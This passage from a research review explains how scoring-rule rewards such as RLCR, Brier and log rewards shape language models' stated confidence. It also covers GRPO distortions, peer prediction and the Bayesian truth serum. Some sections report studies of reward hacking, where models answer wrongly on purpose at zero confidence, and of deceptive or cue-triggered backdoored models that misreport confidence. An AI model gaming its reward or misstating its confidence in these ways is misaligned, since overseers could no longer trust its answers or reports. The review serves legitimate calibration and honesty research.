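Much of the fall in calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 comes from lowering the general level of confidence. The correctness-only model had not been trained to state its confidence, and nearly all its reports were between 90% and 100%. A program that attached "62%" to every answer from the RLCR model would have almost no calibration error, because about 62% of those answers are right. Its Brier score would be about 0.24 (0.62 × 0.38), compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The AUROC is better evidence that the model learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It was 0.69 for RLCR and 0.50, no better than chance, for the correctness-only model.

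The researchers also checked whether the gain came from the reward or from the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

A separate model trained to predict whether the answers were right did almost as well as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an ECE of 0.07, and matched it on mathematics. This approach requires a second large model, but training that model can't push the first one toward wrong answers. On the datasets outside the training task, RLCR was slightly better calibrated than the separate model, though still not well calibrated. When the researchers sampled several incompatible answers to a question from these datasets, the RLCR model's confidences in them often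 added up to more than 100%.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later found that RLCR produced lower accuracy than correctness-only training in three models trained on mathematics. Average accuracy on mathematics tests was 54.8% rather than 56.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 66.0% rather than 66.6% for Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% rather than 59.5% for a Llama model with eight billion parameters. This does not contradict the proof, which shows that the best answer earns the most reward but not that training with RLCR will find it as quickly as correctness-only training does. The small reward for improving on hard questions may partly explain the lower accuracy.

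### When models learn to fail

The proofs show which rewards favor deliberate errors, but not whether a model will learn to make them. Experiments on this gave mixed results.

Damani and colleagues built a small task in which reward hacking should be easy. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the log reward chose "−1", an invalid option, with 0% confidence on nearly every question, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. The RLCR model was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But the researchers had told both models in the prompt that they could answer −1 with confidence 0 if they were really unsure, so neither had to discover this strategy. With the log reward on HotpotQA, accuracy fell only to 59.5% and the model did not collapse.

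Tan and colleagues ran a broader comparison in July 2026 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used two mathematics datasets (BigMath and DeepMath), HotpotQA, and a modified HotpotQA with two of the source paragraphs removed at random. The table shows the accuracy after training with each reward:

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
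| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and double Brier term | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and log score at 0.19 weight | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
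| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 31.7% | 29.2% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 64.4% |

Without a reward for being right, the models stopped answering correctly altogether. Some models trained on hackable rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On the modified HotpotQA, training with a double Brier term reduced accuracy by 16% of its original value on easy questions and by 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, because deliberate errors increase the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below one half. The log score, which has a higher cut-off, reduced accuracy more at every level of difficulty. Failures concentrated on hard questions are also harder for a trainer to notice. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy could even rise during training while the model learns to answer some questions wrongly.

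The same two rewards destroyed accuracy on DeepMath but hardly changed it on HotpotQA. Average difficulty doesn't fully explain the difference. The hard BigMath questions have an average accuracy of 32%, well below both cut-offs, yet the double Brier term had almost no effect on them. The average may be misleading because the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose depends on the model's chance of being right on each question. If the model is nearly certain to be wrong, an honest attempt at very low confidence earns about as much as a deliberate error, so hacking gains it little. Under the double Brier term, the gain from a deliberate error is largest when the model has a 25% chance of being right. The model also has to produce some low-confidence failures before training can reinforce them. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for hacking to future work.

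Non-hackable rewards did not guarantee full accuracy. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under these rewards as largely similar to that under correctness-only training, but the Brier-log hybrid is a clear exception on DeepMath. It scored 29.2% on hard questions, compared with 41.9% for correctness-only training, and 33.1% on easy ones, compared with 53.1%. When the chance of being right is low, the hybrid gives an honest attempt only about half the reward that RLCR does, so it provides even less encouragement on difficult questions.

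### Rewards that favor high or low confidence

Two rewards can both favor reporting the true chance of being right, yet penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Suppose that chance is 0.7. Under RLCR, reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 lowers the expected reward by 0.04 compared with reporting 0.7. Under the Brier-log hybrid, reporting 0.9 lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. A model that can't judge its chances exactly therefore does better under the hybrid if it errs on the low side.

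Tan and colleagues constructed one family of rewards with this bias toward underconfidence and another with a bias toward overconfidence. The more extreme rewards in the second family come closer to rewarding correctness alone, with no penalty for exaggerated confidence. The team ordered eight rewards from correctness-only at the overconfident end to the Brier-log hybrid at the underconfident end, and trained three small models with them.

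The models' average confidence, relative to their accuracy, generally followed this order. On BigMath, the model trained only on correctness was the most overconfident, followed by the one trained with the most extreme of the overconfident rewards. RLCR and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. The one exception to the order was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, which often failed to follow the required format.

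With perfect training, the lean would make no difference, because seven of the eight rewards have the same best report. The differences arise because real training is imperfect. A trainer who fears overconfidence more than underconfidence can choose a reward by its lean, although the hybrid's result on DeepMath shows that this choice can reduce accuracy.

### What other methods reward

Some methods avoid the problem by rewarding only the confidence and shielding the answer from that reward. Stangel, Bani-Harouni and colleagues introduced one such method, Rewarding Doubt, in 2025. It uses a clipped log score. According to Damani and colleagues, the Rewarding Doubt paper showed that applying the reward only to the text that discusses and states the confidence can preserve accuracy. Training then adjusts how the model arrives at its confidence without reinforcing its choice of answer.

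Damani and colleagues tested this protection by applying a Brier reward to a model already trained only for correctness on HotpotQA. When they applied the reward to the whole output, accuracy fell to zero. When they applied it only to the analysis and the confidence, accuracy was 62.0%, the ECE was 0.08 and the AUROC was 0.53. The model's confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall, but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. RLCR, which trained the answer and the confidence together, had an AUROC of 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training may reinforce each other, or that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point.

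ConfTuner uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model generate an answer, check it, and read the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. If the model assigns probability wᵢ to writing the number i, the loss is

Σ wᵢ × (y − i/100)²

This loss is the average Brier score over all the numbers the model might have written. The model does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right, so the loss also discourages random variation in the report. The answer is fixed before the loss is computed, so the model gains nothing by answering wrong on purpose. Training on HotpotQA lowered the ECE on that dataset from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model and from 0.68 to 0.10 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B.

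Wu and colleagues' training rewards both the answer and the confidence. With equal weight on all thresholds, the reward is the same as RLCR's, so their results also test RLCR's reward on a different model and harder questions. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very difficult mathematics problems, accuracy was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% after correctness-only training. A smoothed version of the ECE fell from 0.56 to 0.18, and AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the model was only 5.8% accurate. Training on mathematics reduced its calibration error there from 0.82 to 0.46, but it was still badly calibrated.

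They also tried taking the confidence from the critic, a second network that many reinforcement learning systems use to predict the reward during training. The critic was better calibrated than the stated confidence on BeyondAIME (an error of 0.06) but worse on SimpleQA (0.67). Training rewarded the main model only for correctness, so using the critic's prediction gave it no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

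In another version, the model stated a confidence for each step of its solution, and the reward used the product of these numbers. This made the product better calibrated but left the individual steps overconfident, because the reward gives an incentive for honesty only about the number it scores. For example, ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%, which may be about right for a solution that is probably wrong, even if several of its steps deserve far less than 80%. Using the lowest confidence instead gave better numbers for the steps, but the product was better for the whole solution.

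*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR by having the model list three answers with a confidence for each. The reward is one point for every right answer, minus the average squared error of the three confidences. Each answer's Brier term therefore has a weight of one third, well below the limit of 1, so an honest attempt has a larger advantage over a deliberate error than it does under RLCR. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be right, the model listed 0.77 correct diagnoses per case, compared with 0.65 in three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model.

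Lee and Lee's RL-ARC trains a model to report two confidence scores, one for its answer and one for the reasoning behind it. Its reward is the RLCR reward minus two further penalties. The first applies when the answer is right and grows with the squared gap between the two scores, while the second applies when the answer is wrong and grows with the square of the confidence in the reasoning. In their experiments, RL-ARC recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost and reduced the average ECE on mathematics from 0.22 to 0.18 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.29 to 0.25 for the Llama model.

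But the added penalties mean that the truth is no longer the best report. The penalty for wrong answers gives the model a reason to lower its confidence in the reasoning, and the penalty for right answers then gives it a reason to lower its confidence in the answer to match. If both penalties have the same weight λ and the model can choose both numbers freely, its best stated confidence in the answer is

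p / (1 + λp(1 − p))

With λ = 0.5, an answer that has a 0.6 chance of being right gets the highest expected reward when the model states a confidence of about 0.54. The expected reward still rises with the chance of being right, so the model has no incentive to answer wrongly. Since most models start out overconfident, a reward that favors understatement can improve their calibration even though it doesn't favor honest confidence.

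## Does good calibration after such training show that a report is honest?

On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.37 after correctness-only training and 0.03 after RLCR. A model with a low calibration error can still fail to report which of its answers are more likely to be right. For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 50% of the time on the other half. If it reports 70% for every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. But its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, compared with 0.17 if it had reported 90% and 50%, and its AUROC is 0.50 instead of 0.74.

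Whether the constant report is honest depends on whether the model can distinguish the two halves. If it can't, 70% may well be its belief. If it can, and for example abstains only on the harder half when given the choice, its report leaves out information that it acts on. The calibration error is zero in both cases. The average RLCR reward is only slightly higher for the more informative reports, at 0.53 compared with 0.49.

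Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a milder version of this problem in practice. They trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics problems and compared its results on an easier and a harder test. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Do human distortions have a counterpart in training?

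Risk aversion pulls people's reports toward 50%, but it has no counterpart in an algorithm that follows the average reward.

Hedging disappears for the same reason. A bonus for being right makes one outcome better than the other, but the bonus is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it doesn't change the best report for a given answer. The algorithm also doesn't have to combine two probabilities, as the students in Pittsburgh did, because right and wrong answers appear in training at their actual rates, which gives each outcome its proper weight.

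Flat incentives, under which a small misreport barely changes the average reward, also affect model training. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, reporting 90% instead of 80% lowers the average RLCR reward by only 0.01. The exaggerated report earns 0.03 more when the answer is right, which happens four times out of five, and 0.17 less when it is wrong. A person may ignore such a small average loss. A training algorithm can detect it, but only by averaging over many examples, and a run of right answers will push the reports up in the meantime. Students who saw their earnings after each round also moved their reports toward the ends of the scale.

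### Distortions that come from training

A training algorithm can apply different incentives from the ones the trainer wrote down. GRPO, a common algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed that this division can remove a proper scoring rule's incentive to report honest probabilities.

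Suppose an event has a 0.7 chance of happening and all the reports in the group are close to 0.7. Under the Brier score, a small increase in the report raises the reward at a rate of 0.6 if the event happens and lowers it at a rate of 1.4 if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are both 0.42, so they cancel. But the rewards in the group are also more spread out when the event doesn't happen, in the same ratio of 1.4 to 0.6, so dividing by their standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large. Because the gain is more likely, training pushes the report up, and the same thing happens at the new level. In effect, the division turns the Brier score into the linear rule, under which the best report is always 0 or 1.

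Bereket and Leskovec tested this with the logarithmic rule, for which the same argument holds. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, training with GRPO drove every report to 1% or 99%, the ends of the available scale. The ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although accuracy was almost the same. They calculated that the updates have the same bias with the Brier score, but did not train a model with it.

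All the reports in these groups concerned the same outcome. When a model answers questions, one group can contain both right and wrong answers, and the argument applies directly only to groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Tan and colleagues avoided the issue by training without the division.

A model can also keep its old habits after the training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model writes, and Wang and colleagues prove that the average push toward a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 60% in the other one. The push toward 60% is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote each number half the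 time.

To get around this, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that covered the whole confidence scale, then applied RLCR as before. On mathematics tests, ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.09 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The fine-tuning also taught the model something about its own success rate, so the wider range may not explain all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also overstate the problem a little when they say that RLCR alone fails to improve AUROC. It did not improve AUROC in the measurements during training, but it raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on the mathematics tests.

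Errors by the grader are harder to notice. A proper scoring rule rewards the model for predicting the grader's verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves a version of this for training, showing that a model's best average confidence on a question equals the average reward its answers receive. If the model reports that confidence, a calibration test that uses the same grader will show no error.

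A coarse scale forces the model to round. Tan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best report is then one of the two allowed values on either side of the true chance. Rounding loses information but can make calibration look better. When Wang and colleagues used RLCR to train a model that could only report "low", "medium" or "high", its ECE on unfamiliar tasks was 0.24 and its AUROC 0.64. With probabilities to two decimal places, the ECE was worse, at 0.33, but the AUROC was better, at 0.69.

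Finally, a trainer may combine the scoring rule with ratings from people, who tend to like a confident tone. In an experiment in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026), people chose which of two misleading answers they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of the pairs, they chose the answer that the model had said it could defend more firmly. If such ratings enter the training reward, they encourage overstatement in the same way as the delegation fee discussed earlier.

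### Does stated confidence follow correctness or commitment?

Kumaran's study tested what a model's stated confidence measures. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, answered questions from up to four tests and rated their confidence, with prompts that did not mention abstaining. Each model then saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to a fictitious user or replaced it with "I don't know".

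Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and confidence format, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference over 23 combinations was not distinguishable from zero. The pattern for stated confidence was the same in reasoning models as in the others.

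A gap of this kind doesn't by itself mean that the report is flawed. Suppose the model that is right on 90% of one half of its questions and 50% of the other half reports those numbers honestly, and abstains whenever it reports 50%. Its confidence then predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because some of its 90% answers are wrong.

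Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should not have predicted abstention either. This argument depends on token probabilities capturing nearly all of the model's evidence about correctness, which is plausible for these four models. It is less plausible for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

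The internal activations of Gemma 4 31B supported the same conclusion. A simple classifier predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, using activations from just after the model had answered and before it saw the question about abstaining. A similar classifier for correctness reached only about 0.66. Pushing the activations in a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

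Kumaran did not train any of these models on a scoring rule, and the experiments don't identify what in the models' training produced the pattern. But the result complicates the idea of training for honest confidence. Under the working definition of belief, a reported number that follows the model's commitments is in one respect faithful. A calibration reward trains the model to report how likely its answer is to be correct. Unless the model's decisions change as well, its reports could become more accurate while matching its beliefs less closely.

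### Can the other measures of confidence serve as a check?

An obvious way to check a confidence report that was rewarded in training is to compare it with a measure that wasn't, such as the share of sampled answers that agree. This comparison would be most convincing if agreement were itself a good measure of uncertainty. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that it often is in base models. In more than 650 evaluations, they drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size.

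Their explanation is that initial training uses the logarithmic rule. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from that answer would help it predict its training text, and training tends to find improvements this easy to learn. This works only if the model can anticipate, before its first word, how its answers will be distributed. It usually can't when it has to reason first. Base models that reasoned about mathematics were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of their samples.

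Later training can worsen calibration on this measure. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models fine-tuned for conversation were overconfident. They also compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both better calibrated than the third version, which was fine-tuned and then trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

Training can also make token probabilities less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training with GRPO raised the token probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. Lee and Lee trained two Qwen models only for correctness on mathematics. On other kinds of question, the token probabilities of the models' answers had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, little or no better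 than chance. But in a similar model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72 on that task, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence.

Adding a calibration reward does not reliably keep the samples varied. Puri and colleagues drew three answers per case from models trained to give a single answer, and measured the share of answers in each set that were distinct. If all three answers agreed, the share would be 33%. On medical diagnosis, it was 62% after correctness-only training and 50% after RLCR. On the modified HotpotQA, it was 59% after correctness-only training and 62% after RLCR. They give no comparable figure for the original model, so we can't tell how much variety the training removed.

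A mismatch between a model's stated confidence in an answer and how often it gives that answer across samples is poor evidence of dishonesty. Reinforcement learning can make a model answer "St. Louis" in all ten samples even though its belief in that answer is 0.7. An honest model would then still report 70%.

A match between stated confidence and agreement between samples can also mislead. All the samples may share the same error, so both numbers are too high. The two measures also come from the same parameters, so rewarding one can change the other. Wang and colleagues found that their fine-tuning on stated confidence also improved the calibration of token probabilities and of agreement between samples. Some training makes the numbers match on purpose. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tries to teach a model to state its own agreement rate, and a match after that would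 show only that the training had worked.

Agreement between stated confidence and sampled answers is better evidence of honesty when the model wasn't trained to produce it and when it holds from question to question. If stated confidence drops on exactly the questions where the samples disagree, both measures probably draw on the same information. But that is little evidence that the level of confidence is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that stated and token-based confidence can rise and fall together while the model remains overconfident.

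Another check is to compare the stated numbers with each other. The RLCR model's confidences in rival answers often added up to more than 100% on unfamiliar tasks, but on HotpotQA Damani and colleagues found totals close to 100%, as they should be when only one answer can be right. If the confidences total 130%, they can't all be honest reports of a single set of beliefs. Each might still be honest on its own, since a model can reason its way to a different belief in each sample.

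### New tasks, prompts and decisions

If training had taught a model to report what it knows about its own accuracy, the skill should carry over to other kinds of question. Three groups have tested RLCR in this way. The table compares each original model with its RLCR version on tasks unlike those in training:

| Experiment | Training questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
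|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mathematics | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
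| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Calibration improved every time, but in the last four rows the ranking of answers hardly improved. A model that had only learned to state lower numbers would produce much the same result. The training on HotpotQA is the clear exception. It included many questions with missing information, which may have taught the model to recognize when it lacked the information it needed, but a single experiment can't establish that.

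There is less evidence on new prompts. Damani and colleagues told their HotpotQA model to skip the written analysis of its uncertainty, and its ECE on other tasks rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still well below the original model's 0.40. Wang and colleagues tried four confidence formats but trained a separate model for each, so their results don't show whether a model trained on percentages would be equally well calibrated in words. Asking "Are you sure?" halfway through a conversation departs even further from the training format. No one has yet tested models trained with RLCR under the changes of context that moved confidence so much in models without this training.

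There is less evidence about decisions. The three groups show that a program can make good use of the trained numbers, for example by giving more weight to confident answers in a vote. Wu and colleagues built their reward from abstention thresholds, but there too a formula, not the model, turns the stated number into a decision. No published study appears to have checked whether a model trained on a scoring rule bets, searches or abstains in line with its new numbers. That test matters most if belief is defined by how the model acts.

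### Shaped by reward or deliberately false?

A model's report can differ from its belief because training made the reported number more likely, without any deliberate misreporting. The model misreports deliberately when it represents one probability but reports another for the effect the report will have.

There is strong evidence that rewards can shape reports without any intention. In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the "language model" was a table with an adjustable number for each pairing of the 20 categories with the 99 possible reports. The table had no beliefs to hide, yet training made it report 99% for every event with a true chance above one half. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also explains, without assuming deception, why some ordinary models always state a confidence near the maximum. It describes this as a failure of readout, in which useful information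 inside the model doesn't reach the number it writes.

The delegation game comes closer to deliberate misreporting, because the prompt gave the model the true odds. But the model may only have been playing its assigned role.

Asad and colleagues studied models that give false answers, either on instruction or under pressure in a made-up scenario. The models rated how likely each answer was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. They typically rated their deceptive answers as unlikely to be true, but gave higher ratings for how firmly they could defend them. The truth rating stayed low when the researchers showed the model its answer in a new conversation without the instruction to lie. In the best cases, this rating separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of 0.99 when the prompt had requested a falsehood and 0.89 when it hadn't.

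Asad and colleagues also tested published models that had learned to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a morning timestamp. They kept versions that were right at least 90% of the time without the cue and at most 60% of the time with it. Some of these models rated their false answers as very likely to be true. A calibration test on questions without the cue would have missed this. We can't tell from the ratings whether a model was lying about its confidence or had learned to attach a high rating to those answers, and Asad and colleagues acknowledge that such self-reports don't establish what a model believes.

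None of these models had been trained with a scoring rule to report its confidence. Future work could fill that gap by running the delegation game on the same model before and after RLCR, with the odds stated in the prompt. If the trained model exaggerated equally with and without the fee, the exaggeration would more likely be a habit from training. If it exaggerated only when offered the fee, its good calibration elsewhere would give little reason to trust its reports where it has something to gain.

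## What can be done when the answer cannot be checked or the report changes the outcome?

If nobody ever finds out whether an answer is right, a scoring rule's payment can depend only on the report. A participant with a belief of 0.2 and one with a belief of 0.9 would then be paid the same for any given report, so the same report is best for both and the rule can't distinguish them. Rules for scoring written text have the same limit. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule for scoring students' reviews of each other's homework, which compares each review with an instructor's.

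Spot checks can be enough. If a grader checks a random tenth of the answers and the participant can't tell which, reporting truthfully is still the best strategy, although a misreport lowers the average score by only a tenth as much as it would if every answer were checked. The methods below are for questions where even spot checks are impossible.

### Scoring one answer against another

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method called peer prediction. Two people judge the same thing separately. The method uses the first person's answer to forecast the second person's, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule, using the second person's actual answer in place of the missing outcome.

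Suppose two reviewers read a model's summary of a long document that nobody will check in full. Half of such summaries are accurate. A careful reviewer finds an accurate summary accurate 80% of the time, and an inaccurate one accurate 20% of the time. A reviewer who finds the summary accurate should expect the other to agree with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The mechanism therefore treats a report of "accurate" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other reviewer will say "accurate", and a report of "inaccurate" as a forecast of 0.32 that they will. Under the quadratic rule with a maximum of $1, a reviewer earns 90 cents if the two agree and 54 cents if they don't. An honest reviewer averages 78 cents, and one who reports the opposite of what they found averages 65 cents.

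This works only if the mechanism uses the 50%, 80% and 20% figures, both reviewers know them, and the other reviewer is honest. Both could write "accurate" every time without reading anything. They would always agree and earn 90 cents, more than they earn by being honest, and neither could gain by switching alone. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a mechanism that doesn't need to know the probabilities in advance. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe the score as the sum of two parts:

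information score = log(share who gave your answer / average predicted share)

prediction score = Σ actual share × log(your predicted share / actual share)

The average is a geometric mean, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The prediction score is highest when the prediction matches the group's actual answers. The information score rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

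In a hypothetical example, a large group of reviewers reads the same accurate summary, and 80% call it accurate. Those who found it accurate predict that 68% of the group will call it accurate, and the rest predict 32%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 58% for "accurate" and 37% for "inaccurate" (geometric means need not add up to 100%). A reviewer who says "accurate" scores log(0.80/0.58), or 0.31, and one who says "inaccurate" scores −0.62. If the summary were inaccurate, the two scores would swap. A reviewer who found it accurate believes there is an 80% chance that it is, and so expects to score 0.13 by saying so and −0.43 by saying the opposite.

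A minority answer can score highest. If 30% of people say "inaccurate" but the average prediction was 15%, that answer scores 0.69. Honest answers have a higher expected score because people treat their own impression as evidence of what others will think, so they expect their opinion to be more common than the group predicts.

The proof assumes a very large group whose members start from the same prior beliefs, form their impressions independently given the true state, and expect everyone else to be honest. An answer that everyone gives and everyone predicts has an information score of zero, so a group no longer gains by agreeing on one answer. But if everybody reports the opposite of what they found, they get the same scores as if everybody had been honest. And when the two parts of the score have equal weight, as in the language-model experiment below, the scores always add up to zero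 across the group, so an honest group's total is no higher than a unanimous group's.

### When the peers are copies of one model

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a small model, SmolLM3-3B, against sycophancy, the tendency to change an answer to suit the user. They trained it on 800 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's opinion, and computed the reward without using the correct answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 replies, each with an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". The GRPO algorithm reinforced the replies that scored well. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under the user's pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

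The effects are large, but the researchers trained each version only once. In two runs the replies became unanimous, so every reply scored zero and training had nothing to reinforce. One of these runs used a version without the prediction score, which also lost the whole improvement.

Samples from one model suit the theory in that they start from the same prior, because they share the same parameters and prompt. But they reveal only the model's own distribution of answers. If the model answers "Chicago" in 90% of samples when nobody is pressing it, "Chicago" counts as the honest answer to the Olympics question under the truth serum. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, point out more generally that if everyone's information is perfectly correlated, the group holds only one opinion. Accuracy probably rose in the sycophancy experiment because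 the model already favored the right answer to most of these questions and the user's opinion had displaced it.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a form of peer prediction in which a separate "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another's. The second participant's score is the logarithm of the later estimate minus the logarithm of the earlier one. If its answer raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.4, it scores log 2, or 0.69. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters.

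The method was less reliable in other tests. When one copy of a model had instructions to be honest and another to deceive, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) but fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56).

The method was also weak against coordinated errors. With four copies of Llama and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once at least two copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still earned more when two copies were deceptive, but results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues prove their theorems for a participant who deceives alone and leave collusion to future research, but copies of one model can give the same false answer without colluding.

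Using different models as peers may help less than one would hope. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranked 105 models by how unusual their one-word answers were. Even among the 15 most unusual, the median model gave a unique answer only 4% of the time. Models that answer alike don't necessarily make the same mistakes, but the similarity makes it hard to assume they are independent.

Neither experiment elicited the probability that an answer is right. The truth serum elicits only one number, the predicted share of replies.

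### Looking for contradictions

Another approach is to ask for several probabilities and check whether they fit together. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a simple example. An agent assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. If it is willing to bet at those odds, it will buy a ticket on the first for 60 cents and a ticket on the second for 50 cents, where the winning ticket pays $1. The agent spends $1.10 and gets back $1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows no Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution could produce all of them.

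*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026) applied this test to 15 models. The models saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. Each question was asked in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges but 81.67% to the two combined, instead of their sum, 78.33%. Staking a third of a dollar on each of three bets at these probabilities would guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents.

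The researchers searched for the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. If the probabilities are adjusted as little as possible to make the whole set coherent, this profit equals the largest change to any one of them. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, so the largest correction to a set of Mistral's forecasts was about 20 percentage points on average. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.91).

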